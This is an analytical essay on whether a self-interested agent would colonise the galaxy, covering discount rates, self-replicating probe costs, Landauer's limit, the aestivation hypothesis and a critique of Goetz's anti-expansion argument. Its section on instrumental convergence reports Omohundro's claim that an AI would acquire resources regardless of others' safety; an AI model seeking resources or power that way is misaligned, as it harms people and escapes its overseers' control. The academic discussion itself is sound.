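# Would a self-interested agent colonise the galaxy? Discount rates, opportunity cost and the shape of returns to capital

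## The choice between investing at home and sending a probe

Interstellar colonisation is the settlement of planetary systems around other stars by living people or machines. Most writing on the subject concerns whether a technological civilisation could do it and how long it would take. Whether it would be worthwhile, and for whom, is a separate question that depends on what the colonising agent wants. An agent is anything that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a very long-lived person, an artificial intelligence, or a civilisation that acts as a single agent. The agent considered here is self-interested and wants as much valuable computation as it can get, meaning computation it cares about, such as its own thought and experience.

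Such an agent has two main uses for its resources. It can build energy collectors and computers in its home system and start using them soon. Or it can send a self-replicating probe to another star, where the probe builds collectors and computers and perhaps launches further probes.

A probe would take years to return anything, even from the nearest star. Nothing travels faster than light, and Proxima Centauri, the star nearest the Sun, is about 4.2 light-years away, so even a probe moving at almost the speed of light could not get a first signal home in under eight years. The Milky Way contains about 2.5 × 10^11 stars, according to *Eternity in six hours*, a study of colonisation (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). It is about 100,000 light-years across, and a colony 75,000 light-years away, towards the far side, could return nothing until at least 150,000 years after the probe's launch.

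The question usually comes up in discussions of the Fermi paradox, which is that intelligent life seems likely to have arisen many times, yet we see no trace of it. If almost every agent able to attempt colonisation stood to gain from it, that absence would be harder to explain.

### Resources as a means to almost any end

Many writers on artificial agents treat acquiring resources as useful for nearly any goal. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, try to acquire resources with no regard for anyone else's safety. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same means serve many ends. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not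 dead which can eternal lie*, applied the assumption to civilisations. They held that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and that the capacity to process and store information is a good measure of how much value an agent could produce.

Gallow doubts the thesis. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's present desires, but he did not think such an agent more likely than not to favour acquiring resources. His doubt hardly applies to the agent considered here, whose desires are not random. It wants computation, which requires matter and energy, so more of both would help it.

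The problem is a condition attached to the thesis. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep acquiring resources without limit to recheck its count, but only if this required no relevant sacrifice. A mission does require a sacrifice, because the energy and machinery it uses could have run computers at home for the agent's own benefit, starting almost at once. Bostrom also notes that a very high discount rate (a steep markdown of later benefits) could lead even an agent without rivals to leave a technology undeveloped.

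It is also unclear how much a distant star's output would benefit the agent. In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane accepts that any advanced civilisation would want to amass resources, but concludes that it would have little use for material from other stars, since carrying it home would take more resources than producing the same thing locally. Information compresses well and takes few resources to send, so an agent that stays at home could receive discoveries, designs or the results of long calculations. But the star's power would be spent light-years away, and an agent that values its own experience gains from computation there only if the results help it or if something at the colony counts as the agent itself.

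Several of the usual arguments for expansion do not apply to a purely self-interested agent. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, cites survival after the home star's death, intelligence about possible enemies, the growth of knowledge, and the good of additional human lives. The paper includes an estimate that each second of delay in colonising the local supercluster of galaxies forfeits about 10^14 potential lives, but such an agent gives those lives no weight. Survival does matter to it, but the Sun's death will not be a pressing threat for billions of years.

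### How a self-replicating probe spreads

A spacecraft that builds copies of itself from materials it finds is often called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann. On arrival, the probe brakes and lands on an asteroid or a small planet. It lays out its first solar collectors, uses their power to mine and refine the material around it, and builds more collectors and machinery. The additional power speeds up the mining. Once the industry is large enough, it can make computers, or launchers and new probes, or both.

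The agent's accounts depend on who pays for the probes. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) points out that self-replication shifts the energy and economic burden onto the advancing mission, so the sender pays for the first generation and the colonies pay for the rest. If every probe produced two more, 38 doublings would produce more probes than the galaxy has stars (2^38 is about 2.7 × 10^11). Wiley cites earlier estimates that filling the galaxy this way would take between 4 million and 300 million years.

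Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that colonisation would proceed in short hops. In their scheme, a system with enough power launches probes directly at a vast number of targets, both near and far, because a longer trip requires little beyond a longer wait. Two or three generations of probes would reach nearly every star. The time needed to fill the galaxy matters less to a self-interested agent than it does in the Fermi debate, because the agent's first return comes from its first colony.

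### What one mission costs

Armstrong and Sandberg set out to show that a civilisation could begin colonising every reachable galaxy with modest resources. They assume that anything that occurs in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, can eventually happen under human control, and that any task someone can perform can be automated. From these assumptions they derive a 30-gram replicator, the part of the probe that arrives and copies itself, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms. They compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure. Their upper bound is 500 tons, from a cautious design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

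A fixed launcher in the home system, such as a coilgun (a long row of electromagnets), can accelerate the probe, but the probe must carry its own rocket to stop the replicator at its destination, and the mass of fuel required rises steeply with speed. Using a fusion rocket to brake 30 grams from 80 percent of the speed of light requires a probe of about 14 tons at launch. Braking from 99 percent would require more than a billion tons. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on three combinations. The masses, speeds and energies in the table are theirs, and the last two columns are calculated from them for a target 4.2 light-years away, excluding construction time.

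| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Energy per probe | Time in which the Sun emits it | Earliest signal home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 3.2 × 10^18 J | 8 nanoseconds | 8.4 years |
| Fusion | 15 tons | 80% | 9.0 × 10^20 J | 2.4 microseconds | 9.5 years |
| Fission | 35 tons | 50% | 4.9 × 10^20 J | 1.3 microseconds | 12.6 years |

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year. Roughly 5.5 × 10^24 joules of that reaches the Earth. A millionth of the Earth's share, 5.5 × 10^18 joules, makes a convenient round figure for the energy of one fast mission, and the Sun emits that much in about 14 nanoseconds. It is close to what the antimatter probe would draw from a launcher that wastes half its power, which is the efficiency Armstrong and Sandberg assume. (They print nearly the same number for a 1 kg probe with no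 rocket, but this looks like a misprint: 1 kg at 99 percent of light speed has a tenth of that energy, and such a probe could not stop at a nearby star.)

The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion case. Launching about 1.5 billion probes, two for each galaxy within reach, would take six hours of the Sun's output, given collectors that capture a third of it. The energy needed is this low largely because the replicator is small. With 500-ton replicators, the same programme would take 11,400 years. The energy per probe would rise about 17 million times, but a single mission would still need only between a seventh of a second and 40 seconds of sunlight, depending on the rocket (calculated from the paper's figures).

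Their account of the home system also hints at how long a colony would take to build. They describe taking Mercury apart to make a Dyson swarm, a cloud of independent collectors around a star. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each batch of material takes five years to become collectors in orbit, and the new collectors power further mining, so growth is exponential and Mercury is gone in a little over 31 years. If a colony built at the same pace, a finished swarm 4.2 light-years away could be sending results home about 40 to 44 years after launch. That estimate is probably too short, because a 30-gram machine must first make the square kilometre of panels, but a colony could also start transmitting long before its swarm was complete.

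All of these energy figures leave out the research, the construction of the collectors and the launcher, and the probes that fail. The antimatter figure also assumes that making the fuel wastes no energy. Such omissions can matter even for a much more modest machine. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), a design study, compares launch costs alone and finds that partial self-replication saves money only above a certain number of probes. Higher development costs, which the comparison excludes, would reduce the saving.

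Failures look easier to allow for. For the longest and fastest intergalactic flights, Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes per target, because a grain of dust can destroy a probe at such speeds. Dust is much denser inside a galaxy, but the distances are far shorter. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points of their design. Launching 40 fast probes would take less energy than the Sun emits in a microsecond. The energy needed for research and construction is harder to bound. But even if it equalled a day of the Sun's output, some six trillion times the launch energy, a colony around a similar star would collect that much in a day. On energy alone, the mission looks far more than worthwhile, so a case for staying at home has to rest on the delay, on what the energy could have done in the meantime, or on how little of the colony's output benefits the sender.

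### The launch inequality

A small investment model brings these considerations together. The agent should launch if

φF·e^(−rT)/r > C

C is the amount of valuable computation that the agent gives up at home to send the mission. F is the colony's yearly output, in the same units. T is the number of years from launch until the first return reaches home. The captured share, φ (phi), is the fraction of the colony's output, from 0 to 1, that counts as a benefit to the agent that sent the mission. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the agent marks down later returns, for whatever reason. The constant e is about 2.718.

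The left-hand side is a present value, the amount that would be worth as much to the agent today as the whole stream of later returns. A benefit of one unit that arrives after t years has a present value of e^(−rt). The colony delivers φF every year from year T onwards, and adding up those payments, each with its own markdown, gives

∫ φF·e^(−rt) dt, from t = T to infinity, = φF·e^(−rT)/r

Dividing by r turns an endless yearly income into a lump sum. At 2 percent, an income of one unit a year for ever is worth 50 units at the moment it begins. The factor e^(−rT) then discounts that lump sum for the time T before the income begins.

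In an invented example, a mission costs 100 units, the colony yields 20 units a year, the sender captures half of that, and the first return arrives after 50 years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the sender's 10 units a year are worth 500 units when they start and 184 today, which is more than the mission costs, so the agent launches. At 4 percent, they are worth 250 when they start and only 34 today, so the agent stays at home. The break-even rate, r*, at which the mission is worth exactly what it costs, is about 2.7 percent.

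The left-hand side is proportional to the colony's output and to the captured share, but it falls exponentially with the delay. At 2 percent, 115 more years of waiting cancel a tenfold increase in output. If the wait is long enough, a moderately impatient agent may therefore prefer to invest at home, even when the star is very large and the probe very cheap.

The model treats the colony's income as constant and endless, although stars burn out. This hardly matters at a discount rate of 2 percent, because income after the first thousand years adds almost nothing to the total, but at a rate of zero the formula breaks down. The model also leaves out further probes that the colony might launch, so it may understate the return. C can include the cost of failures. If half of all probes are lost, the agent pays for an average of two launches per colony.

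In this model, discounting alone doesn't imply that an agent must eventually stop expanding. It might seem to, because the light-speed limit means an agent's resources can grow only as some power of elapsed time, while exponential discounting shrinks the value of later gains much faster. Bostrom answers that discounting also shrinks the investment a later probe requires. Seen from today, a mission launched in 100 million years has both its investment and its return multiplied by the same tiny factor, so the comparison between them is the same as for a launch now. Discounting therefore counts against a mission only through the delay between investment and return.

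Each of the following sections examines one term of the inequality. They start with the discount rate, covering what happens when it is zero, what would raise it above zero, and whether a mind that thinks faster must discount more steeply. The cost C depends on how fast capital could have grown at home. Counting F in plain units assumes that the agent values a second star's worth of computation as much as the first. The value of φ depends on whether a distant colony's thoughts are in any sense the sender's own. Rivals complicate the comparison with C, because someone else may take a star that the agent leaves alone.

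## Total valuable computation and the agent that does not discount

At a discount rate of zero the launch inequality breaks down, because an endless income that the agent never marks down adds up to an infinite amount. Yet zero is the rate that fits the agent's goal most literally. Wanting as much valuable computation as possible most naturally means wanting the largest sum over all time:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from now until the last computation ends

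Here v(t) is the yearly amount of valuable computation at time t. An operation performed a trillion years from now adds the same amount to the total, V, as one performed today. The agent may still want some results early, for instance to design a better probe, but only because having them early raises the total.

No star shines for ever, so the sum over a colony's life is finite. If the colony runs for L years, an agent that does not discount should launch if

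φFL > C

The delay T no longer appears. It matters only if it shortens L, which can happen because the star burns fuel while the probe travels.

### Four goals that sound alike

An agent that "maximises computation" might be maximising its current computing speed, the growth rate of that speed, or a discounted sum of its computation, rather than the undiscounted total. In an invented example, an agent produces 100 units of valuable computation a year at home, where its star will last 10 billion years. It can carry on as it is, devote the first year's output to better computers that raise its yearly output by 20 percent, or devote that output to a mission that adds 100 units a year from year 50 onwards.

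| Plan | Output this year | Output next year | Sum discounted at 10% a year | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^12 |
| Upgrade at home | 0 | 120 | 1,086 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
| Send a probe | 0 | 100 | 912 | 2.0 × 10^12 |

Carrying on gives the highest present speed, upgrading gives the fastest growth and the largest discounted sum, and the probe gives by far the largest total.

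Arguments for staying at home often switch from one of these goals to another. In one common argument, a replicator, an agent that wants to make more of itself, has no reason to leave because better hardware would double its numbers sooner and with fewer resources than any probe. The claim about hardware is probably true while such improvements last (the section on opportunity cost discusses how long they can), but it concerns the growth rate, and it doesn't follow that staying gives the larger total. A high growth rate at home is a reason to upgrade before launching. The agent in the example could upgrade in the first year and launch in the second, for a total of at least 2.2 × 10^12 units, more than under any of the three plans.

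Slow communication does not reduce the amount a colony computes. A fast mind would wait at least 20 years for an answer from a colony ten light-years away, and some argue that this makes the colony of little use. The delay does limit what the colony can add to the agent's present thinking, and it may lower the captured share. But if the goal is total valuable computation, late returns do not count against a mission. Anyone who objects that they come late is discounting, and needs to justify it.

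### Energy, temperature and the cost of erasing a bit

When energy is the scarce resource, an agent's total computation is the energy it collects multiplied by the number of operations it gets from each joule. Sandberg and colleagues take a star's lifetime energy output to be proportional to its mass, which gives about 1.2 × 10^44 joules for a star like the Sun. A star radiates away only about 0.07 percent of its mass, so an agent that could turn all of the star's mass into energy would get roughly 1,500 times as much.

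The number of operations per joule has a limit that comes from thermodynamics. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, gives the least energy needed to erase a bit, that is, to reset a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, derive it in a few steps. A cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. After the reset only one state is possible, so the cell's entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so something else must gain at least k ln 2. If that something is a very large body at temperature T, such as the sky, then adding that much entropy to it means adding heat of kT ln 2. Energy is conserved, so the agent has to supply the heat as work:

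E ≥ kT ln 2

The energy required is proportional to the temperature of whatever receives the heat. In open space, the heat goes into the cosmic background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, which cools as the universe expands. The dates and the two future temperatures below come from Sandberg and colleagues, and the energy figures are calculated from the formula.

| Where the heat goes | Temperature | Least energy to erase a bit | Bits erased per joule |
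|---|---|---|---|
| A room on Earth | 300 K | 2.9 × 10^−21 J | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| Cosmic background today | about 3 K | 2.9 × 10^−23 J | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| Background in about 270 billion years | 10^−8 K | 9.6 × 10^−32 J | 1.0 × 10^31 |
| Background in about 1.4 trillion years | 2.67 × 10^−30 K | 2.6 × 10^−53 J | 3.9 × 10^52 |

The last temperature is the lowest the background can reach, because the horizon of an accelerating universe emits a tiny amount of radiation.

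Present machines are far from these limits. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for low-energy circuits, puts the switching energy of CMOS, the technology of ordinary chips, about six orders of magnitude above Landauer's bound. An agent that began with such chips could therefore improve its efficiency about a millionfold at home, while a second star would only double its energy. This potential gain does not favour staying, because a better chip design would work at the colony too, and the agent could send it there by radio. The improvement multiplies both F and C, so the comparison between them is unchanged.

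### Reversible computing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy dissipation for erasing information, but a computer need not erase anything at each step. An ordinary AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate's outputs contain enough information to recover its inputs. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* notes that such gates have no fundamental lower bound on dissipation.

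Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 how to make any computation reversible. The machine stores every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards until its working memory is blank. In principle, the machine uses energy only to set up the input and write the output.

This weakens the link between energy and computation, and is the best argument from physics for staying at home. If a few watts could power any amount of computation, an agent would seem to have little use for another star's energy.

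Some operations still dissipate energy, however. New memory has to start blank, and blanking N cells dissipates at least N times kT ln 2. Incoming data fill blank cells, which the agent must erase before reusing them. Heat and quantum tunnelling also flip stored bits. An error-correcting code can move an error into a spare cell, but the agent then has to erase that cell. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the dissipation to measurement instead, but taking in data would then still dissipate energy.

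Faster computation also uses more energy. Bennett and colleagues point out that running a computation at a finite rate creates entropy, in an amount per operation inversely proportional to the time allowed for it. Running slowly reduces this friction but gives errors longer to build up. If an operation lasting τ seconds creates a/τ of entropy through friction and bτ through errors, the total is smallest when τ = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab) (a calculation from their description). The entropy created per operation can therefore become very small but cannot reach zero.

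Experiments and designs are consistent with this. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (2025) concerns circuits that move bits without needing to erase them. Herr (2025), in *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic*, makes standard gates reversible by copying their inputs, but erasing each copy dissipates kT ln 2. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, reports that adiabatic CMOS, which recovers part of its switching energy, still moves thousands of kT per logic node. Loss proposes a gate based on electron spins that could use less energy than the Landauer scale, but it would use about a hundred times that scale with the losses assumed for a demonstrated device.

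If the remaining costs became negligible, the total would depend on how many machines the agent had, how fast they ran and how long they lasted. A second planetary system would provide matter for more machines, so it would add to the total unless the first system could perform an infinite amount of computation by itself. Sandberg and colleagues think that is impossible, because data and hardware decay over very long periods and repairing them uses energy that must eventually run out.

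### The undiscounted comparison

Once the losses in the launcher and the collectors are counted, the antimatter probe designed by Armstrong and Sandberg takes about 1.8 × 10^19 joules of sunlight. This is about 1.5 × 10^−25 of what the Sun gives off in its lifetime. The heavier fusion and fission probes need between 2 and 5 parts in 10^23. (These shares, and the other figures in this comparison, are calculated from the two papers' numbers.)

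In exchange, the agent may gain a whole star. If that star resembles the Sun, the antimatter mission is worth its launch energy as long as the agent counts more than about 10^−25 of the colony's output as its own. Research and construction increase this minimum share, but it remains small. Even if they used the Sun's entire output for a century, the minimum would be only 10^−8, and an agent that counted just a millionth of the colony's output as its own would get back a hundred times the energy it spent.

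Distance hardly matters either, because the agent loses only the light that the destination star gives off during the trip. In the time a fast probe takes to cross 75,000 light-years, a Sun-like star gives off less than a thousandth of one percent of its lifetime output.

Energy and delay therefore give such an agent almost no reason to stay at home. It would need another reason, such as having no use for more than one star's worth of computation, or gaining nothing from thoughts that take place elsewhere. The comparison assumes that the agent would otherwise spend the mission's energy directly on computing. Reinvesting that energy in a growing home economy would be worth more.

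### The aestivation hypothesis

An agent that does not discount also has to decide when to use its resources, and the table of erasure energies suggests that it should wait a very long time. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković used this idea to propose an answer to the Fermi paradox. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through a hot season, is that advanced civilisations are lying dormant until the universe gets colder.

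The aestivation hypothesis rests on the claim that even a civilisation using reversible computers must erase some bits, and that erasing a bit takes energy proportional to the surrounding temperature. The cosmic background is now at about 3 K and will fall to 2.67 × 10^−30 K, so a joule saved until then would erase about 10^30 times as many bits. On these figures, the mass-energy of the Earth would eventually power more computation than burning the whole observable universe could power today. A civilisation that wants the most computation in total should therefore expand, secure its raw materials, switch almost everything off, and wait about a trillion years before doing most of its computing.

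An agent that cares only about the total eventually stops waiting because the background temperature has a floor. Once the background stops cooling, waiting brings no further gain. If waiting always let the agent do more computation with the same energy, it would never use that energy, and its total would be zero.

The hypothesis requires six assumptions to explain why we see no other civilisations. Some civilisations matured long before ours, can expand over large volumes, have solved their internal coordination problems, and can hold their territory against others. At least some of them choose to aestivate, and a sleeping civilisation is nearly invisible.

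The factor of 10^30 is an upper limit, and Sandberg and colleagues say that practical gains would be lower. Computers generate heat, so a civilisation the size of a galactic supercluster that used only one watt would sit at about 3 × 10^−11 K, far above the temperature floor. Near the floor, shedding the heat of a single erasure would take 10^17 years. The scenario they consider more realistic runs at 10^−8 K, for a gain over today of about 3 × 10^8, but it lasts more than 10^44 years, and protons may decay before then. If all the energy had to be used within 10^33 years, the working temperature would be 7.6 × 10^−6 K and the gain about 400,000 (both gains are calculated from the temperatures). Either gain would still be enormous for an agent that does not discount.

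A civilisation that discounts the future at all is harder to persuade to wait. The paper argues that a mature civilisation has removed most threats to its survival, and so has less reason to discount the future in case it does not survive to see it. There may also be a selection effect, since only patient civilisations would undertake projects on this scale. A mature civilisation has already learned most of what it can from the present universe, so it misses little by sleeping. The paper also cites the philosopher John Broome's argument that it may make sense to discount the prices of commodities but not wellbeing.

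Their most distinctive argument concerns subjective time. A civilisation that runs as software could pause itself for a trillion years. If it discounts only the time it experiences, it would not discount for the pause, and from its perspective it would become vastly richer in the next moment.

An agent that pauses must still discount for danger, because accidents and theft can still happen while it waits. A gain of 10^30 after 1.4 trillion years is worth the wait only if the discount rate is below about 5 × 10^−11 a year (calculated from the paper's figures). Even a one in ten billion chance each year of losing everything would be too high. The hypothesis therefore depends on extremely reliable guards. The proposed guards are autonomous systems with many backups, left awake to watch the territory and stop anyone else from using it up.

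A sleeping agent may also miss something it needed to know. An answer in the online discussion *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy* suggests that an agent may need the results of its computation early to influence the fate of the universe. It adds that the universe might tear itself apart in about 20 billion years, in what cosmologists call a Big Rip. Sandberg and colleagues expect any Big Rip to come late enough that waiting would still be worthwhile. But the point about early results applies even to an agent that does not discount, since they may protect everything that comes later.

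### The reply by Bennett, Hanson and Riedel

The main objection to the hypothesis concerns its physics. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel accept Landauer's principle but deny that an agent has to radiate its waste heat into space. They argue that erasure uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's actual entropy and the maximum possible at its present energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any time, whatever the temperature of the cosmic background.

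An engine running between a hot block of matter and a cold one produces work, which can drive a machine that moves entropy out of a computer's memory and into the cold block. This can continue until the blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends on how far from equilibrium the blocks were at the start, not on the temperature of the sky. Today's universe is full of temperature differences, like those between stars and the cold matter around them. An agent can use them now without giving up a larger reward later.

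Bennett and colleagues trace the mistake to a hidden assumption that the agent's energy store can supply a lot of work but cannot absorb a significant amount of entropy. The agent would then have to put its waste entropy into the background.

They do find conditions under which waiting is better. The agent must first control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop it from running down by itself. It must then have used up every difference within that matter, leaving it all at one temperature. Its only remaining source of work is then the temperature difference between its matter and the cooling sky, and drawing on that difference early greatly reduces the total computation it can do. Suppose the matter and the sky both start at 3 K and the sky cools to 0.3 K. By their formula, an agent that waits until the sky reaches 0.3 K can erase 6.7 units of bits, where the size of a unit depends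 on the matter's heat capacity. An agent that runs its engine each time the sky cools by 10 percent gets a total of about 0.13 units, and one that runs it at every 1 percent gets about 0.012 (calculated from the formula). Small temperature differences yield very little because the yield shrinks with the square of the difference.

Even then, the agent could delay the need to wait by building a large insulated box, trapping some background radiation inside, and using the contents as a new cold reservoir while the rest of its matter was still warm. Each box takes matter, so the falling temperature of the sky is another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including inert matter already at equilibrium.

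The reply seems right about the present universe, since the thermodynamics behind it is standard and does not depend on any particular machine. Its account of the far future is less certain because, as Bennett and colleagues warn, their model leaves out the thinning of the background radiation, which might invalidate both their conclusions and those of the original paper.

The one remaining reason to run computers slowly is that it saves negentropy by reducing friction, as Hanson notes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*. But an agent that intends to run slowly should still start as soon as it can, and it would also need to stay active enough to notice and respond to an attack.

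The two sides agree that the agent would send probes. In the original hypothesis, it expands first because later gains multiply whatever it has collected. In the reply, it expands because negentropy is useful immediately and more matter will help it later. Sandberg and colleagues allow for civilisations that wait at home and are content with what their own system will eventually provide, but they connect this with bounded goals, which a limited amount of computation can satisfy. They also call waiting at home risky because more expansive civilisations may be around.

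A quiet agent may already have sent probes to every star within reach and then gone dormant, leaving only guards behind. It would still have reason to protect its stock of mass-energy. Sandberg and colleagues suggest looking for signs that something is holding back the processes by which galaxies permanently lose matter, such as collisions that fling gas and stars into intergalactic space. Preventing those collisions would take engineering visible across enormous distances, so its absence is evidence against dormant agents that want to save all the mass-energy they can.

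## Time preference, interest rates and the return on a mission

An agent that gives every year equal weight has little reason to stay at home, but even a modest discount rate can give it one. The right rate depends on why the agent discounts.

### Reasons to discount

Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit just because it comes later. An agent with a pure time preference of 5 percent a year would choose 100 units of its own thought now over 104 next year, even if both were certain and it had nothing to invest in.

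A market return can lead an agent that cares about all years equally to make the same choice. If it can lend 100 units today and get 107 back next year, it should turn down a project that costs 100 today and pays 105 next year, because lending would leave it with more.

An agent may also discount future income because it might lose that income. If it faces a constant yearly risk h of loss, through theft, war or its own destruction, its chance of still receiving the income after t years is e^(−ht), the same formula as for discounting at rate h. The researcher Carl Shulman, who set out an investment case for interstellar missions in 2018, argues that investors who lose 2 percent of their wealth to tax every year must discount by at least 2 percent, however patient they are. Wars and revolutions that destroy or seize investments have a similar effect.

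An agent's discount rate is the sum of its risk and its pure time preference, so an agent with a yearly risk of 2 percent and a pure time preference of 1 percent discounts at 3 percent. Adding a market rate to this would usually be a mistake, because market rates already reflect lenders' impatience and their fear of losing their money. An agent that can borrow and lend freely should judge a safe project by the market rate alone. Its own impatience then affects only how soon it spends the proceeds.

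A rational selfish agent must discount for danger, unless nothing can harm it. It must also account for the return on other investments while it has any, though growth at home cannot stay exponential forever. Neither rationality nor selfishness requires pure time preference. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a philosophy paper, traces the view that a rational person should have none, known as temporal neutrality, back to ancient times. It quotes John Rawls, who held that a rational person has equal concern for all parts of their own life. Such a person may give less weight to a later benefit because it is less certain, but not because it is later.

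Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a moral case against pure time preference in *Against Discount Rates*. He finds it absurd that clean water for a poor family should matter 5 percent more in 2008 than in 2009. At that rate, he calculates, a civilisation spread across the Milky Way 100,000 years from now would matter 10^−2,227 times as much as one today. A selfish agent can ignore the argument about fairness between people. Rawls's version is harder for it to ignore, because the agent's own later self loses out.

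Yudkowsky also reports Shulman's argument that if each year matters 5 percent more than the next, the distant past matters astronomically more than the present. An AI with that preference would have reason to devote all its resources to attempting time travel, however poor the odds. It could avoid this by discounting in both directions from the present, but its preferences would then change as time passed. One commenter replies that an agent without a discount rate has a similar problem, since it would devote all its resources to any slim chance of escaping the end of the universe. The reply has some force, but it concerns how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous gains, and discounting for time is an odd way to address that.

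### Whether discounting has to be exponential

The launch inequality uses a constant rate, which makes the discount exponential. Many economists regard this as the only rational form of discounting because Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that someone who discounts exponentially will keep following a plan each time they reconsider it. An agent that discounts in another way may pay to arrange one outcome and later pay again to undo it.

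*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* finds a gap in how this result is usually applied. In experiments, many people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, yet would wait the extra week if both payments were a year away. No exponential discounter has both preferences. But people who have them can be exploited only if they change their minds when the year is up, and some may not. To predict a change of mind, one must also assume that a person will judge a week's delay next year as they do today. The few experiments that questioned people again later found that a substantial number judged the same delay differently the second time.

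An agent can therefore discount unevenly without contradicting itself, provided it ties its discount rates to calendar dates. Suppose it discounts at 5 percent a year until 2200 and not at all after that. Its ranking of any two future dates never changes, so nobody can profit from a reversal. A commenter on *Against Discount Rates* adds that an agent able to rewrite itself would want to fix its discounting to dates in this way, whatever its present pattern, so that its later selves could not change it.

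Strotz's result doesn't support impatience, because a discount rate of zero is also constant. The philosophy paper then defends exponential discounting by deriving it from a strict form of temporal neutrality, but that derivation doesn't determine the rate either.

The form of discounting matters a great deal for a slow mission. Under hyperbolic discounting, a common model of how people behave, a benefit t years away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. With k at 7 percent, a colony that runs for 10 billion years is worth about 270 years of undiscounted output if the first return takes 50 years, and about 207 if it takes 5,000 (calculated from the formula). With exponential discounting at 7 percent, a colony whose first return takes 5,000 years would be worth practically nothing.

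### Goetz's case against expansion

In *Rationalists don't care about the future* (2011), Phil Goetz argued that growth limited by the speed of light cannot keep up with an exponential discount, so an agent maximising its discounted utility need not consider expanding beyond its own planet.

Goetz worked this out for a simplified galaxy, a flat disc 100,000 light-years across with 100 billion stars, densest at the centre and thinning steadily to nothing at the edge. Colonists start at the centre, spread at the speed of light, and make full use of each star the moment they reach it. After t years they hold about 120t² − 0.0016t³ stars. Utility each year is proportional to the number of stars held. He drops the second term, which overstates the payoff in later years.

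His discount rate comes from investment returns, which he takes to double money about every ten years, so a benefit loses half its value with each decade of delay. The rate is a = 0.1 × ln 2, or about 6.9 percent a year, and the discounted total is

∫ 120t²·e^(−at) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = 240/a³

Goetz gives this total as 6,006 and the part from the first ten years as 5,805, so that everything later accounts for only 3.3 percent. He has these the wrong way round. To integrate over the first ten years, he needed to subtract the value of his formula at year ten from its value at year zero. His 5,805 is the value at year ten, which is the part that comes afterwards. The first ten years contribute about 200 out of 6,006, so they hold 3.3 percent and the later years hold 96.7 percent. (Both of his figures also lack the factor of 120, which doesn't affect the shares.)

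A commenter noticed this and ran the integral through several programs, which gave 24,008 for the first ten years and 720,667 for all time, again a share of 3.3 percent. Goetz replied that this failed a sanity check, because if value halves every decade, about half the total should come in the first ten years. That would be true of a constant income, but in his model the colonists hold four times as many stars after twenty years as after ten. He thought the software was probably at fault and declined to look further.

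With the figures corrected, Goetz's formula implies that half the value arrives within about 39 years, 97 percent within the first century, and only about 0.01 percent after two centuries. He is therefore right that the very distant future contributes almost nothing to the discounted total, but wrong that the first decade contributes nearly all of it.

His second case assumes minds that think a hundred times faster and discount by the time they experience, which makes the rate 693 percent per calendar year. His figures for this case are correct, and the years after the tenth account for only about 2 × 10^−27 of the total. The next section covers whether a fast mind would discount this way.

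Several other commenters attacked the premise, pointing out that utility need not be discounted exponentially, or at all. Goetz answered that only exponential discounting is consistent, but a rate of zero is also consistent, as is a schedule tied to calendar dates. A stronger objection is that he took his rate from the market return. One commenter compared two investors who behave identically today, one who cares less about later years and one who is saving to buy something in the distant future. The market return can't be used to tell them apart. But the second investor discounts only for as long as growth lasts, and another commenter noted that Goetz's own physics rules out exponential growth for ever. If the speed of light limits growth to a power of time, interest rates must eventually fall, and an agent that took its discount rate from them would have to lower it too.

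The limit is also uncertain. Goetz credits Shulman with pointing out that some loophole in physics might allow exponential expansion, for instance into other universes. If an agent gave this even a 1 percent chance, and thought its holdings could then grow faster than it discounted, its expected discounted total would be infinite. That is probably a better reason for the agent to revise its preferences than to launch a probe, but the possibility does undermine the claim that exponential discounting always outweighs growth.

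### Why a small far-future share can still justify a mission

Even a correct version of Goetz's calculation would not show that an agent should stay at home. It compares the value of an expansion's later years with that of its earlier years, but the decision to launch depends on how the returns compare with the cost. An agent should still pay a billionth of the total value to reach later years that hold a thousandth of it.

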